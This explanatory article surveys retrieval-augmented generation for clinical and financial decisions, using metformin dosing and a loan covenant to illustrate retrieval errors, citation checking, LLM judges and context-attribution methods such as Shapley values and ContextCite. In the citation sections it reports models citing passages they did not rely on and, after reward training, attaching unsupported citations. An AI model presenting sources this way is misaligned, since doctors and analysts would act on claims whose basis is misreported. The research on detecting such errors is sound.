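# Explanations and confidence scores in retrieval-augmented generation for clinical and financial decisions

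## How a retrieval-augmented system answers, and what its users need to know

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component finds passages in a collection chosen by the operator and adds them to a language model's input, and the model uses them to answer a question. A hospital might load clinical guidelines and drug labels, and a bank might load its loan agreements and company filings. Without retrieval, the model has only its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training and stores in its numerical parameters. Es, James and colleagues (2023) note in *Ragas* that this knowledge stops when training stops and is weak on facts that the training text seldom mentions. With RAG, the operator can update the documents without retraining the model, and the model can cite passages that a reader can look up. Some systems add a confidence score, a number meant to indicate how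 likely the answer is to be correct.

The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, who cut Wikipedia into 21 million pieces of up to 100 words and trained a search component and a text generator together. In one version of their design every retrieved document had an explicit weight. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$,

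$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

Here $z$ runs over the $k$ best-matching documents, $p(z \mid x)$ is the probability that the search component gives to document $z$, and $p(y \mid x, z)$ is the probability of the answer given that document. Each term in the sum shows how much its document contributed. The standard pipeline today instead pastes all the passages into one prompt for a general-purpose model. This removes the sum and its weights, so evidence about a passage's influence has to come from another source.

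### From documents to an answer

A doctor may want to know whether a patient with impaired kidneys can take metformin, a drug for type 2 diabetes. The US drug regulator, the FDA (2016), bases its advice on the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood. The FDA says patients with an eGFR below 30 should not take metformin. It recommends against starting the drug when the eGFR is between 30 and 45, but if a patient already takes metformin and the eGFR later falls below 45, the doctor should weigh the benefits and risks of continuing. The advice for a patient with an eGFR of 40 therefore depends on whether the patient already takes metformin.

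A credit analyst may ask whether a borrower is within its debt covenant, a promise in the loan agreement to keep a financial measure within a limit. Compass Diversified's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, gives the company's amended loan terms. The company must keep its net debt under 5.75 times its yearly earnings for the quarter ending in September 2026, 5.25 times for the next two quarters, 5.00 times for the two after that, and 4.50 times from then on. A ratio of 5.4 would be within the limit in September but over it in December.

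Before anyone asks a question, software converts the documents to plain text, splits them into passages (also called chunks) and builds a searchable index. Conversion can corrupt the text. The loan agreement marks deletions with a strikethrough and insertions with a double underline, so a converter that drops the formatting turns a reduction from 40% to 25% into "4025%". Splitting can separate a passage from the context needed to find or understand it. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025), which sorts errors by the stage that causes them, gives the example of a question about why the Philippines has so many typhoons. The search missed the passage with the answer because that passage mentioned only "the country". Splitting could cause a similar problem in a drug label if the line on starting metformin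 fell in one passage and the line on continuing it in the next. The loan agreement is harder still, because the ceiling is in section 7.11 and the definitions of debt and earnings it depends on come more than seventy pages earlier.

Developers reduce these losses by letting neighbouring passages overlap and by storing headings and dates alongside the text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes both practices in its account of a practical system. Dates matter a great deal for metformin because its US labels changed in 2016. Before then, the labels used blood creatinine alone to assess kidney function and advised against the drug for some patients who may now take it. If an index holds both versions, it contains two official answers, and without dates the model has little basis for telling which is current.

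When a question arrives, the system turns it into one or more searches. Keyword search finds exact terms, which suits drug names and section numbers. Dense search uses a second model to convert the question and every passage into vectors (lists of numbers), then ranks the passages by how closely their vectors point in the same direction as the question's:

$$\text{sim}(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

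Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, so a search for "renal impairment" can find "reduced kidney function". Many systems run both kinds of search. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim et al., 2026) calls retrieval "the primary decision-making component" of a RAG system, since it determines which parts of the collection the model receives.

Similar text is not always relevant. The FDA notice has a separate rule about stopping metformin around scans that use iodinated contrast, with thresholds of 30 and 60, and most of its wording matches the rule the doctor needs. The loan agreement uses the same leverage ratio in a table of interest rates and in restrictions on prepaying other debt and acquiring subsidiaries, where the limit is already 4.50. An analyst whose system retrieved one of those restrictions might wrongly see a breach in September.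 Even the right clause gives only the maximum ratio, so the search also has to find the borrower's current debt and earnings, which are in other documents.

Vector similarity is only a rough measure of relevance, as *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) explains, so many systems add a reranker, a slower and more accurate model that reorders the candidates. Only the top few go forward, so a passage the answer depends on can be lost. For example, the loan agreement has a short clause that excuses any failure to meet the financial covenants in the quarters ending in June and September 2025. If the reranker placed that clause just below the cut-off, the language model could report a default that had not occurred under the contract.

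Finally, the software builds a prompt from the question, the remaining passages and some instructions, often including a request to cite a source for each claim. The model writes its answer one word fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on the prompt and the model's parameters. The system does not separate information in the passages from what the model learned in training. Lewis and colleagues considered this a strength because their system could sometimes answer correctly when no retrieved document contained the answer.

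What a model learned in training can help or mislead the doctor and the analyst. The model may have learned the old creatinine rule from text written before 2016. EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization), the earnings figure in many covenants, has a textbook definition, but this loan agreement defines it differently, excluding the share of income that belongs to minority owners. Leung and colleagues call the general problem parametric overreliance. In their example, a model calculated a company's total liabilities by adding and subtracting acquisitions and financings, when it should have abstained (declined to answer) because the documents did not contain enough information. Models also misread documents. In another of their examples, a model treated December as earlier than October.

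### What a wrong answer costs

A patient with failing kidneys who takes metformin risks lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that the FDA describes as potentially deadly. Treatment guidance on the website of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information classes it as a medical emergency that needs hospital treatment. Withholding the drug without cause is also harmful, because untreated diabetes can damage the nerves, kidneys and heart. Under the loan agreement, a breach of the leverage ceiling is an immediate event of default, without the thirty-day grace period that applies to some other promises, and the lenders may then demand full repayment. Wrongly reporting a breach could lead a bank to stop lending to a sound borrower.

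Reading the sources in full would catch most of the errors above, but people use these systems largely to avoid doing so. The loan agreement is more than 140 pages long, and Fan (2025), in *Position Paper*, notes that clinicians make high-stakes decisions under time constraints. Users often have to rely on a quick look at a citation or a score instead.

Users also have to be able to justify the decision afterwards. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) argues that a recommendation alone is rarely enough in medicine, where professionals need credible evidence behind it and may have to account for what they did. Lending has similar demands, sometimes in writing. When the borrower in the Compass filing reports a default, it must describe "with particularity" every provision that it has breached. A model that answers only "yes" doesn't provide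 this evidence or detail, even if it adds a confidence score of 92%.

### Four questions about an answer

Someone deciding whether to rely on an answer may be asking any of four things, and a different signal bears on each.

| The user's question | Signal that should answer it | Property at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | A link or passage number that leads to a real document | Existence |
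| Does it support the claim? | The citation, after a check against the passage | Groundedness, citation correctness |
| Did the model use it? | Context attribution, a score for how much each passage changed the answer | Citation faithfulness |
| How likely is the answer to be right? | A confidence score | Correctness |

Whether a cited source exists is the easiest question to settle. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes references to documents that do not exist from references to real documents that do not support the claim, and reports that models invent references even when they can search the web. In a closed collection, simple software can catch invented references by checking whether the cited passage was in the prompt. But a real document can still be the wrong one, as with the old metformin label.

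An answer is grounded if the retrieved passages, taken together, support its claims. A citation is correct if the passage it names supports the claim it is attached to. Suppose a model states the 5.25 ceiling for December and cites the interest-rate table. The citation is incorrect, but the claim is still grounded if the covenant clause was also in the prompt. An answer can be grounded and correctly cited but still be false, for example if it relies on a superseded label.

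Whether the model used a source depends on whether the source influenced its output. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which finds a source that supports the output, from contributive attribution, which finds a source that influenced it. The paper's contributive sources are mostly training documents, but the distinction also applies to retrieved passages. A citation is faithful if the passage supports the claim and also influenced the model in making it. A model might produce "not below 30" from parametric knowledge and then attach the FDA notice because it agrees. The doctor would see the same sentence and the same correct citation whether or not the notice influenced the answer.

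A hospital that loads a revised label expects the system's answers to reflect it, but a model that was never relying on the label may keep giving the old threshold. An ordinary citation cannot rule this out, because the model generates the citation along with the rest of its text. Context attribution provides more direct evidence. One way to do it is to remove a passage and see whether the answer changes.

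A confidence score estimates only how likely an answer is to be right. Fan makes the general point that explanations in medical AI give reasons for an output without expressing how reliable it is, and that uncertainty estimates do the opposite. A doctor could not record a score of 90% in a patient's notes as the grounds for a prescription. A correct citation doesn't establish how likely the whole answer is to be right either, because the answer may still misread a date or leave out an exception.

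### Two words to watch

Research papers use "faithfulness" for at least two of these properties. In Ragas, a widely known toolkit for scoring RAG systems automatically, Es and colleagues call an answer faithful if its claims can be inferred from the retrieved text. Their score is the fraction of the answer's statements that the text supports. This measures groundedness, so an answer can get full marks even if the model wrote it entirely from parametric knowledge, as long as the passages happen to agree. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) reserve the word for citations that reflect what the model relied on, and note that earlier papers had used it for citation correctness.

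The term "attribution" is also ambiguous. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) shows that an "attribution metric" may measure whether a passage is on the right topic, whether human judges think the passage supports a generated sentence, or whether a short factual claim follows from the passage.

"Groundedness" and "citation correctness" are clearer terms for whether the retrieved passages support an answer, with "faithfulness" kept for claims about whether the passages caused the model to give it. When a paper does not distinguish the two, readers can usually tell from its method which one it measured. Comparing the answer with the text of the passages measures only support. Testing whether the model used the passages requires changing them and observing the effect on the answer, or examining the model's internal workings while it writes.

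## How citations are produced and checked against their sources

The model may write citations along with the answer, software may add them afterwards, or the model may copy out quotations that software can then look up. The method used partly determines what comparing the answer with its cited passages can show.

### Where a citation comes from

The simplest method is to number the passages in the prompt and tell the model to put a passage number after each claim. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, used this kind of prompt to compare medical question-answering models, and the median model cited something for 87% of its claims. This method does not check whether passage 3 supports a claim marked "[3]". Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, sent 150 prompts to OpenEvidence, a retrieval-augmented tool for clinicians,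 and confirmed no fabricated references among its 4,979 citations. They did not test whether the references supported the tool's claims.

Training can make inline citations worse while it improves the answers. Chen and colleagues trained a medical model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, and at first rewarded only correct final answers. Accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims with no supporting citation also rose, from 16.5% to 31.8%. When the researchers rewarded a correct answer only if every claim's own citations supported it, that share fell to 4.7% and accuracy was 75.1%.

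A system can instead write the answer first and look for sources later, using each claim as a new search query. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches a collection of cancer guidelines again for every fact in an answer. This can supply a reference for an uncited claim, but the match is sometimes wrong. When GPT-4o had to pick the guideline passage behind a fact, its first choice was correct in 75% of cases, and the correct passage was among its top three in 91.9%. Even a correct match shows only that a source agrees with the claim. The passage may not have been in the prompt when the model wrote the answer, and if it wasn't, it cannot have influenced the answer. Inline citations have a less visible version of this problem, called post-rationalization, in which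 the model makes a claim without relying on a passage and then cites one that appears to match.

Quotations give the reader more to check a claim against. The model copies a few words from the source and attaches them to the claim, and software searches the source for the same words. This catches invented quotations without requiring judgment. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen models this way on 222 clinical questions, which another model had written from four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. All fourteen received the same retrieved sections, and eleven attached a genuine quotation to more than 90% of their claims.

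A genuine quotation may not fully support the claim it is cited for. Claude Opus 5 supplied genuine quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. GPT-5-mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin to a pregnant patient, "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but the line it quoted recommends the aspirin and gives no starting date. Most of the claims without full support added details that were not in the quotation, as this one did. In other cases, the model changed "should" to "must" or extended advice for one group of patients to everyone.

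Much of the missing evidence was in the guideline sections given to the models. When Zhang and colleagues had a second model search those sections again, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. Its low score therefore reflects quotations that omitted evidence more than unsupported claims. A doctor who has no time to open the guideline still cannot confirm the twelve weeks from the quotation. The test conditions were also favourable, since every question had an answer in the documents. And because the models wrote each claim before its quotation, the quotation could also have been chosen afterwards to fit the claim.

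### Checking an answer claim by claim

Checking citations begins with splitting the answer into claims, regardless of how the system produced the citations. Some evaluators check whole sentences, while others check atomic facts, the smallest statements that make sense by themselves. "Metformin is unsuitable below an eGFR of 30 and can cause lactic acidosis" contains two atomic facts, and a passage might support only one. The splitter also has to replace pronouns with what they refer to, because nobody can check "it should be stopped" without knowing what "it" is.

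Next, the evaluator pairs each claim with its citations. The evaluator needs a rule for this because a citation at the end of a paragraph might cover the whole paragraph or only its last sentence. Zhang and colleagues count a citation only for the claim sentence just before it. GPT-4.1-mini tended to put its citations at the end of the answer, and under this rule only 49.6% of its claims had one.

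A judge then decides whether the passage entails the claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. The judge may be a small classifier trained on text pairs labelled by people, or a general-purpose language model with written instructions. A classifier returns a probability, and the evaluator chooses the cut-off. Chen and colleagues set theirs at 0.7 for the classifier they used in training. On 200 annotated pairs, it found 84.2% of the unsupported claims, and 87.5% of the claims it flagged were unsupported. It processes only the first 512 tokens (word fragments) of the evidence, so it would miss support further down. A language model can process longer passages and give graded verdicts. Zhang and colleagues used one with four possible verdicts, which were full support, partial support, no support and contradiction.

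The last step turns the verdicts into scores, of which the most common are citation recall and citation precision:

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{claims that their own citations fully support}}{\text{all claims}}$$

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their claim}}{\text{all citations}}$$

Researchers disagree about whether a citation that supports only part of a claim counts towards precision. In *MedCite*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) used citation precision and recall to compare ways of citing medical literature. Retrieving and citing in several rounds scored higher than strong existing methods.

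Suppose the doctor from the earlier example asks about metformin for a patient with an eGFR of 40. The search returns passage A on the FDA's kidney-function thresholds, passage B on scans that use contrast, and passage C on lactic acidosis. The model's answer contains five claims.

| Claim in the answer | Cited | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an eGFR below 30 should not take metformin | A | A supports it |
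| Doctors should not start it at an eGFR between 30 and 45 | A, B | A supports it, B does not |
| A patient already taking it must stop if the eGFR falls below 45 | A | No support: under A the doctor weighs benefits and risks |
| Lactic acidosis can be deadly | None | No citation, though C supports it |
| The dose should be halved below 45 | None | No citation and no support in any passage |

Two of the five claims have full support from their own citations, so citation recall is 40%. Two of the four citations support their claim, so citation precision is 50%. Groundedness is 60% because the passages also support the claim about lactic acidosis, even though the model cited none for it.

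These scores weigh all errors equally. The third claim could lead a doctor to take a patient off a useful drug, yet it lowers recall by as much as the missing citation for lactic acidosis. An answer containing only the first claim would score 100% on all three measures but would not help a patient with an eGFR of 40. Chen and colleagues address this by also comparing each answer with a list of claims that physicians thought it should contain.

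The term "fabrication rate" can also mislead. Chen and colleagues use it for the share of claims for which no single cited passage is sufficient, and they report rates of 31.8% and 4.7%. In the metformin answer the rate would be 60%, and it would include the claim about lactic acidosis, which is true and which the search had found. Claims that combine sources can also be counted as fabricated. A covenant check, for instance, needs both the loan agreement and the borrower's accounts. Neither document entails the conclusion alone, so the conclusion would count as fabricated even if the model correctly cited both.

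### What checks of medical answers have found

SourceCheckup automatically audits the sources that language models cite for medical answers. According to Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, it generates questions like those people ask on medical forums, collects each model's answer and sources, splits the answer into statements and checks each statement against the sources. In an early round, the developers ran five leading models on 1,200 questions, which gave more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. Most of the models struggled to produce relevant sources. Wu and colleagues published the journal version in 2025, and Zhang and colleagues summarise it as finding that half or more of the responses lacked full support. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, notes that even when retrieval-augmented models gave working links, the sources did not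 always fully support their answers.

The share of answers that are fully supported is usually lower than the share of individual claims that are supported. If each claim had a 90% chance of support, independently of the rest, an answer with seven claims would be fully supported only 48% of the time. So sources can support most individual claims even when half the answers lack full support. A doctor acts on particular claims, and can't tell from the figure for whole answers which of them to doubt.

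Vladika and colleagues used claim-level checking to correct answers as well as grade them. Their system writes an answer from retrieved guidelines, splits it into atomic facts, runs a new search for each fact and labels the fact true or false. It rewrites the false ones, checking them again up to three times, and then rewrites the answer. The main experiments used GPT-4o for every step and covered 215 questions. The median answer contained seven facts.

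| Question set | Questions | Facts | Wrong facts caught | Flagged facts that were wrong | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, used to tune the system | 50 | 428 | 78% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
| Prostate and breast cancer, test set | 60 | 404 | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Real cases from a hospital tumour board | 40 | 519 | 46% | 85% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Neurology | 65 | 474 | 52% | 86% | 7.7% | 3% |

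Four physicians rated the test set independently and blind, and a fifth settled ties. One medically trained scientist rated the tuning set and the tumour-board cases under a specialist's supervision. All four physicians agreed in 85% of cases on the test set, but their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was only 0.16. Vladika and colleagues explain the low kappa by noting that nearly all of the system's true-or-false verdicts were correct, so raters who approved every verdict would also have agreed most of the time.

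Outside the tuning set, the system missed about half of the wrong facts. Hallucinations (statements that contradict established knowledge) were the worst kind of error, but made up only 1% to 2% of the facts in the three cancer sets. The system detected 50% of these hallucinations in the tuning set, 38% in the test set and 25% in the tumour-board cases. The abstract's figure of 80% comes from another model, MedGemma 27B, on the tuning questions. The tumour-board result is still the most encouraging, because those questions came from real patients and half of the answers improved.

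The study also compared fact-checking with a simpler method, in which the model criticises its own answer and revises it. On a separate benchmark of guideline questions, self-criticism raised GPT-4o's score by 2.9 points, while fact-checking raised it by 1.1. Smaller open models gained more from fact-checking. However, self-criticism does not link each fact to a guideline, and a doctor would need those links to check the result. Fact-checking requires the model to process about ten times as much text as it did for the first answer.

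### How closely automated judges match physicians

Nearly all of these figures depend on a language model's judgments. To test them, Chen and colleagues took 300 cited claims from two versions of their model and had two physicians independently decide whether the cited evidence supported each one. GPT-5.5, the judge, agreed with the physicians on 91.3% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.82, close to the physicians' kappa of 0.87 with each other. In a separate test on 200 claims, GPT-5.5 judged whether a model's claim meant the same as one on the physicians' list, and it matched the majority view 92.5% of the time (kappa 0.85).

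Other validations had similar results. Stanford HAI reports that SourceCheckup's judge agreed with the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed with one another. On 70 cases, Zhang and colleagues' judge had kappas of 0.86 and 0.81 with two human annotators, both co-authors of the paper. The choice of judge still matters. When Zhang and colleagues ran two other models over the full set of answers, the original judge's kappa was 0.79 with one and 0.65 with the other.

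In the MedAgent-R1 test, physicians and GPT-5.5 disagreed mainly on claims that needed one step of medical inference. One claim was that a patient with an eGFR of 72 needs no dose adjustment, while the cited evidence advised against the drug below 30. Physicians accepted 82% of such inferences and GPT-5.5 accepted 68%. A physician knows that 72 is far above the dangerous range and infers that no adjustment is needed. But the evidence doesn't mention doses, so rejecting the claim is also defensible, and arguably a better guide for a reader without medical training.

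Disagreement on 8.7% of claims is high when the rate being measured is 4.7%. The sample included extra claims that the judge had flagged, so disagreement on ordinary output is probably lower. The judge is good enough to distinguish a model at 4.7% from one at 31.8%, and the physicians found nearly the same gap in their sample (5.2% versus 29.9%). The judge's results are weaker evidence for ranking two systems that differ by only one or two percentage points. A flag on a single claim is best treated as a reason to check the source.

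### Errors that pass the check

Even a judge that always agreed with physicians about whether a passage supports a sentence would miss some serious errors. *Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) describes answers that present one drug's clinical evidence as evidence about another. Suppose a doctor asks about drug X, and the search returns a trial of drug Y, which treats the same disease. The model writes "In a phase 3 trial, 40% of patients responded" and cites the trial. The sentence matches the passage and is wrong only because it appears in an answer about drug X. A judge that sees only the sentence and the passage cannot detect the error.

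Caruzzo and colleagues built a benchmark to provoke misattribution, in which a model attributes evidence about one drug to another. Under the hardest conditions, thirteen models made this error at rates from 8% to 87%. Medical fine-tuning did not help, and models with that training reached 86.7%. The error was less common in ordinary use, with a rate of 7.8% across 740 drug–disease pairs in a deployed system, rising to 13.6% for recently approved drugs. New drugs have fewer published trials, so the search may return more evidence about their competitors. When the researchers removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents, the misattribution disappeared, but the models invented evidence when they failed. A dedicated check on whether the evidence concerns the drug in the question worked much better, catching 98.7% of the cases with 97.0% precision.

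An answer can also mislead by leaving things out. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran 178 health queries through Google's AI Overview and the search engine Perplexity in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*. Thirteen queries were names of diagnoses that most of the medical literature treats as controversial, and both systems mentioned the controversy every time they answered. When the query asked for the condition's symptoms instead, Google's system mentioned the controversy in only 56% of answers and Perplexity in 69%. Answers about the complications of 28 medical procedures seldom indicated how rare the complications were (4% for Google, 5% for Perplexity) or that the procedure had benefits (6% and 10%), even where the sources emphasised them.

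Each complication on such a list may have a good source, so citation precision and recall could both be 100%. One of Google's answers, about double mastectomy for cancer, cited a source for the statement that many patients choose the operation for personal reasons, such as wanting to avoid the cancer's return. It left out the source's point that the operation is no more preventive than less invasive surgery, except in high-risk patients with certain mutations. Wong and colleagues studied patients' searches on systems from early 2025 or before, and current rates may differ. Claim-level scoring would still miss the omission today, because it examines only the claims in the answer. Catching it requires a reference list of what a good answer should include, or a reader who opens the source.

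Support checks also do not test whether the source itself is correct. Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *DREAM* for research agents, which search the web and write long reports. They prepared fifteen pairs of claims, each with one true claim and one plausible false one, and gave every claim a matching citation. As they replaced more of the true claims with false ones, the citation score from an existing benchmark did not change, while a score based on independent searches for outside evidence fell steadily. The citation score was almost certain to stay the same because the researchers had made every citation match, but the result shows that even a perfect citation score does not guarantee that the claims are true. Conversely, of the three open-source agents they compared, the one with the highest score for factual accuracy (58 out of 100) scored under 5 for citations,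 mainly because it rarely cited anything.

Outdated sources, such as the old metformin label, cause the same failure even when nobody has invented anything. Ben Avraham and colleagues tested reports on twenty fast-changing subjects, such as the legal status of TikTok in the United States, against a checklist of current facts. Some reports were up to date, and others simulated writers whose knowledge stopped at an earlier date. The up-to-date reports averaged 79 out of 100, those with a January 2025 cutoff averaged 45, and those with a January 2024 cutoff averaged 22. On an existing benchmark, the up-to-date reports and those with the January 2025 cutoff both scored about 50 for comprehensiveness. A hospital or bank with its own document collection can prevent much of this problem by removing superseded versions, which is easier than detecting them in the answers.

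Source quality is a further problem on the open web. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine*, 72.7% of the 3,081 links that Microsoft's Copilot cited in answers about dietary supplements led to unverified sources, mostly unregulated health websites. The problem is subtler with drug databases, because many of them repackage official records. An ordinary support check would treat a citation to a repackaged record the same as one to the original. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DrugClaw and DrugAudit*, give a citation full weight if it leads to a primary record, such as an FDA label, and half weight if it leads to a site that aggregates such records.

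Checking claims against outside knowledge can catch some of these errors, but it depends on how complete that knowledge is. Because retrieved passages can support a claim that violates a known contraindication, *MedRAGChecker* (2026) also compares claims with a knowledge graph, a database of relations between drugs, diseases and other entities. One of the two graphs in the study covered 94.2% of the entities in the test questions and the other only 62.7%. When a graph lacked the relevant entry, the check marked a correct claim about ibuprofen's gastrointestinal side effects as contradicted.

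## Measuring how much each retrieved document changed the answer

Context attribution measures how much each passage influenced an answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) named the task in *ContextCite*, where the scored parts can be whole passages, sentences or single words.

### Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values

Most methods hold the original answer fixed. The software deletes some passages from the prompt, puts the original answer after what remains, and records how probable the model now finds those exact words. For a question $x$, an answer $y$ and any subset $S$ of the passages, this gives a value function:

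$$v(S) = \log p(y \mid x, S)$$

Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so the natural log of an answer's probability drops by about 2.2 whenever the answer becomes nine times less likely, whether the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1 or from 0.09 to 0.01.

The simplest score is leave-one-out, which is the loss in value when a single passage $z_i$ disappears from the full set $D$:

$$\text{LOO}_i = v(D) - v(D \setminus \{z_i\})$$

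Leave-one-out works badly when two passages carry the same information. Suppose an analyst asks which debt ceiling applies in December, and the search returns three passages. Passage A is the covenant clause, passage B is a credit memo that repeats the ceiling, and passage C describes the borrower's offices. The loan agreement was not in the model's training data, so the model gives the right figure a probability of 0.1 with no passages or with C alone, and 0.9 with A, B or both. (The numbers are invented, and are plain probabilities to keep the arithmetic simple.) Deleting either A or B leaves the probability at 0.9 because the other still contains the ceiling. Leave-one-out therefore gives A and B a score of zero, the same as C, even though the model would rarely produce the right figure if both were missing.

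Shapley values deal with this by looking at every combination of passages. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. For $n$ passages, the value of passage $z_i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{z_i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{z_i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is what the passage adds to a given subset. The fraction is the chance that exactly that subset comes before the passage in a random ordering of all the passages. In half of all orders, A comes before B and raises the probability by 0.8. In the other half, B is already there and A adds nothing. A and B therefore each have a Shapley value of 0.4, and C has a value of zero. Shapley values always add up to the total gain from the documents, which here is 0.8.

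These scores don't help when the model can already answer without the documents. Suppose a doctor asks for the eGFR below which patients should not take metformin, and A and B are now the FDA notice and a drug label with the same threshold. A model that learned the threshold in training might give the right answer a probability of 0.88 with no passages and 0.9 with A, B or both. The documents add only 0.02, so A and B get 0.01 each, even though both fully support the answer and the doctor would be right to cite either.

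Redundancy is common in RAG. Koopman (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, notes that the content needed for an answer may appear in several retrieved documents, in the same or different words. For example, a hospital's collection is likely to contain the same dosing rule in a drug label, a guideline and a local protocol.

Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation because the number of subsets doubles with each added passage. Six passages need 64 runs of the model, and twenty need more than a million. The usual shortcut is to sample some random orders and average over those. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) computes Shapley values for retrieved documents and finds the exact calculation feasible only for small sets. One step in its method also treats the documents as independent, which the paper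 calls unrealistic because documents that answer the same query tend to overlap.

*MaxShapley* (2025) changes the value function so that exact Shapley values take little computation. A language model splits the answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point. The value of a set of sources is the sum of the set's best rating on each point. Overlapping sources share the credit. But because the ratings measure support, a source can score well without having influenced the answer.

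### ContextCite and its successors

ContextCite estimates the effect of each sentence from a small number of random deletions. In each trial, it keeps or drops each sentence with equal chance and records the probability of the original answer. It converts the probability $p$ to a logit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, because a linear model fits an unbounded quantity better than one confined between 0 and 1. It then predicts the logit from which sentences were present, using LASSO, a form of linear regression that pushes most weights to exactly zero. The remaining weights are the attribution scores.

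The push towards zero reduces the number of trials the method needs. Most statements depend on only a few sentences, and the number of trials grows in proportion to the number of those sentences but only logarithmically with the length of the text. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted an accurate model for 98 sentences from 32 trials. The same trials can be used for every statement in the answer, so scoring a second one takes almost no extra computation.

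A linear model assumes that the effects of passages add up, which is false when passages are redundant. In the covenant example, an ordinary linear fit to the probabilities gives A and B 0.4 each, the same as their Shapley values. But it predicts a probability of 0.7 with one of them and 1.1 with both, when the true probability is 0.9 in both cases. The linear scores also shrink faster than Shapley values as redundant passages are added. With five passages that each suffice alone, the linear fit gives each 0.05, while Shapley gives each 0.16. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected this kind of failure when many sources contain the same information, and suggest holding back a few trials to test the fit.

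They describe two more ways to misread the scores. A deletion can change the meaning of what remains, for example by leaving "he" to refer to the wrong person. A statement may also depend on a source only through an earlier part of the answer. If a model writes "The ceiling is 5.25. A ratio of 5.4 would be a breach", the second sentence follows largely from the first. The covenant clause could get a low score for the second sentence, because the scoring deletes the clause but leaves the first sentence in place.

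Later methods mostly try to reduce the number of runs. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) speeds up leave-one-out, which needs one run per source plus one for the full text. It reuses stored calculations for the part of the prompt before each deletion, which saves about half the work without changing the result. It also deletes whole paragraphs first, then tests single sentences only in the paragraphs that matter. Finally, it replaces the large model with a small one from the same family. In tests with models of about 70 billion parameters, the combined method ran up to 300 times faster than plain leave-one-out and stayed closer to its scores than competing methods did. Because it approximates leave-one-out scores, it has the same problem with duplicate sources.

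AT2, from Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, pays most of the cost in advance. Language models contain many attention heads, components that set how much weight each earlier word fragment gets when the model produces the next one. Averaging these weights is a tempting measure of influence, but the ContextCite tests found that it worked nearly as well as ContextCite for one model and quite poorly for another. AT2 instead learns which heads to rely on:

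$$\text{score}(z_i) = \sum_{h} \theta_h \, a_h(z_i)$$

Here $a_h(z_i)$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to passage $z_i$ while the model generates the answer, and $\theta_h$ is a learned coefficient. Training uses 32 random deletions on each of 2,000 examples, or about 64,000 runs. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run and is nearly as accurate as ContextCite-style fits that use many deletions. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. *AttnTrace* (2025) also traces answers through attention weights and reports better results than earlier methods.

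*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) searches for the passages most responsible for an output. It divides the text into groups, scores each group, discards the low-scoring ones and splits the rest in half, repeating until only single passages remain. The number of runs grows with the logarithm of the number of passages. To stop redundant or incomplete combinations from diluting a score, it averages only the largest contributions across its sampled orders (the top 20%, for example). It also combines several scoring methods by taking the highest score.

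One of those methods gives the model each passage alone and measures how probable the answer becomes. This handles duplicates well but misses passages that support the answer only when combined. Wang and colleagues give the example of two statements, that Alice is taller than Bob and that Bob is taller than Charlie. Neither statement alone shows that Alice is taller than Charlie. A covenant check also requires combining documents.

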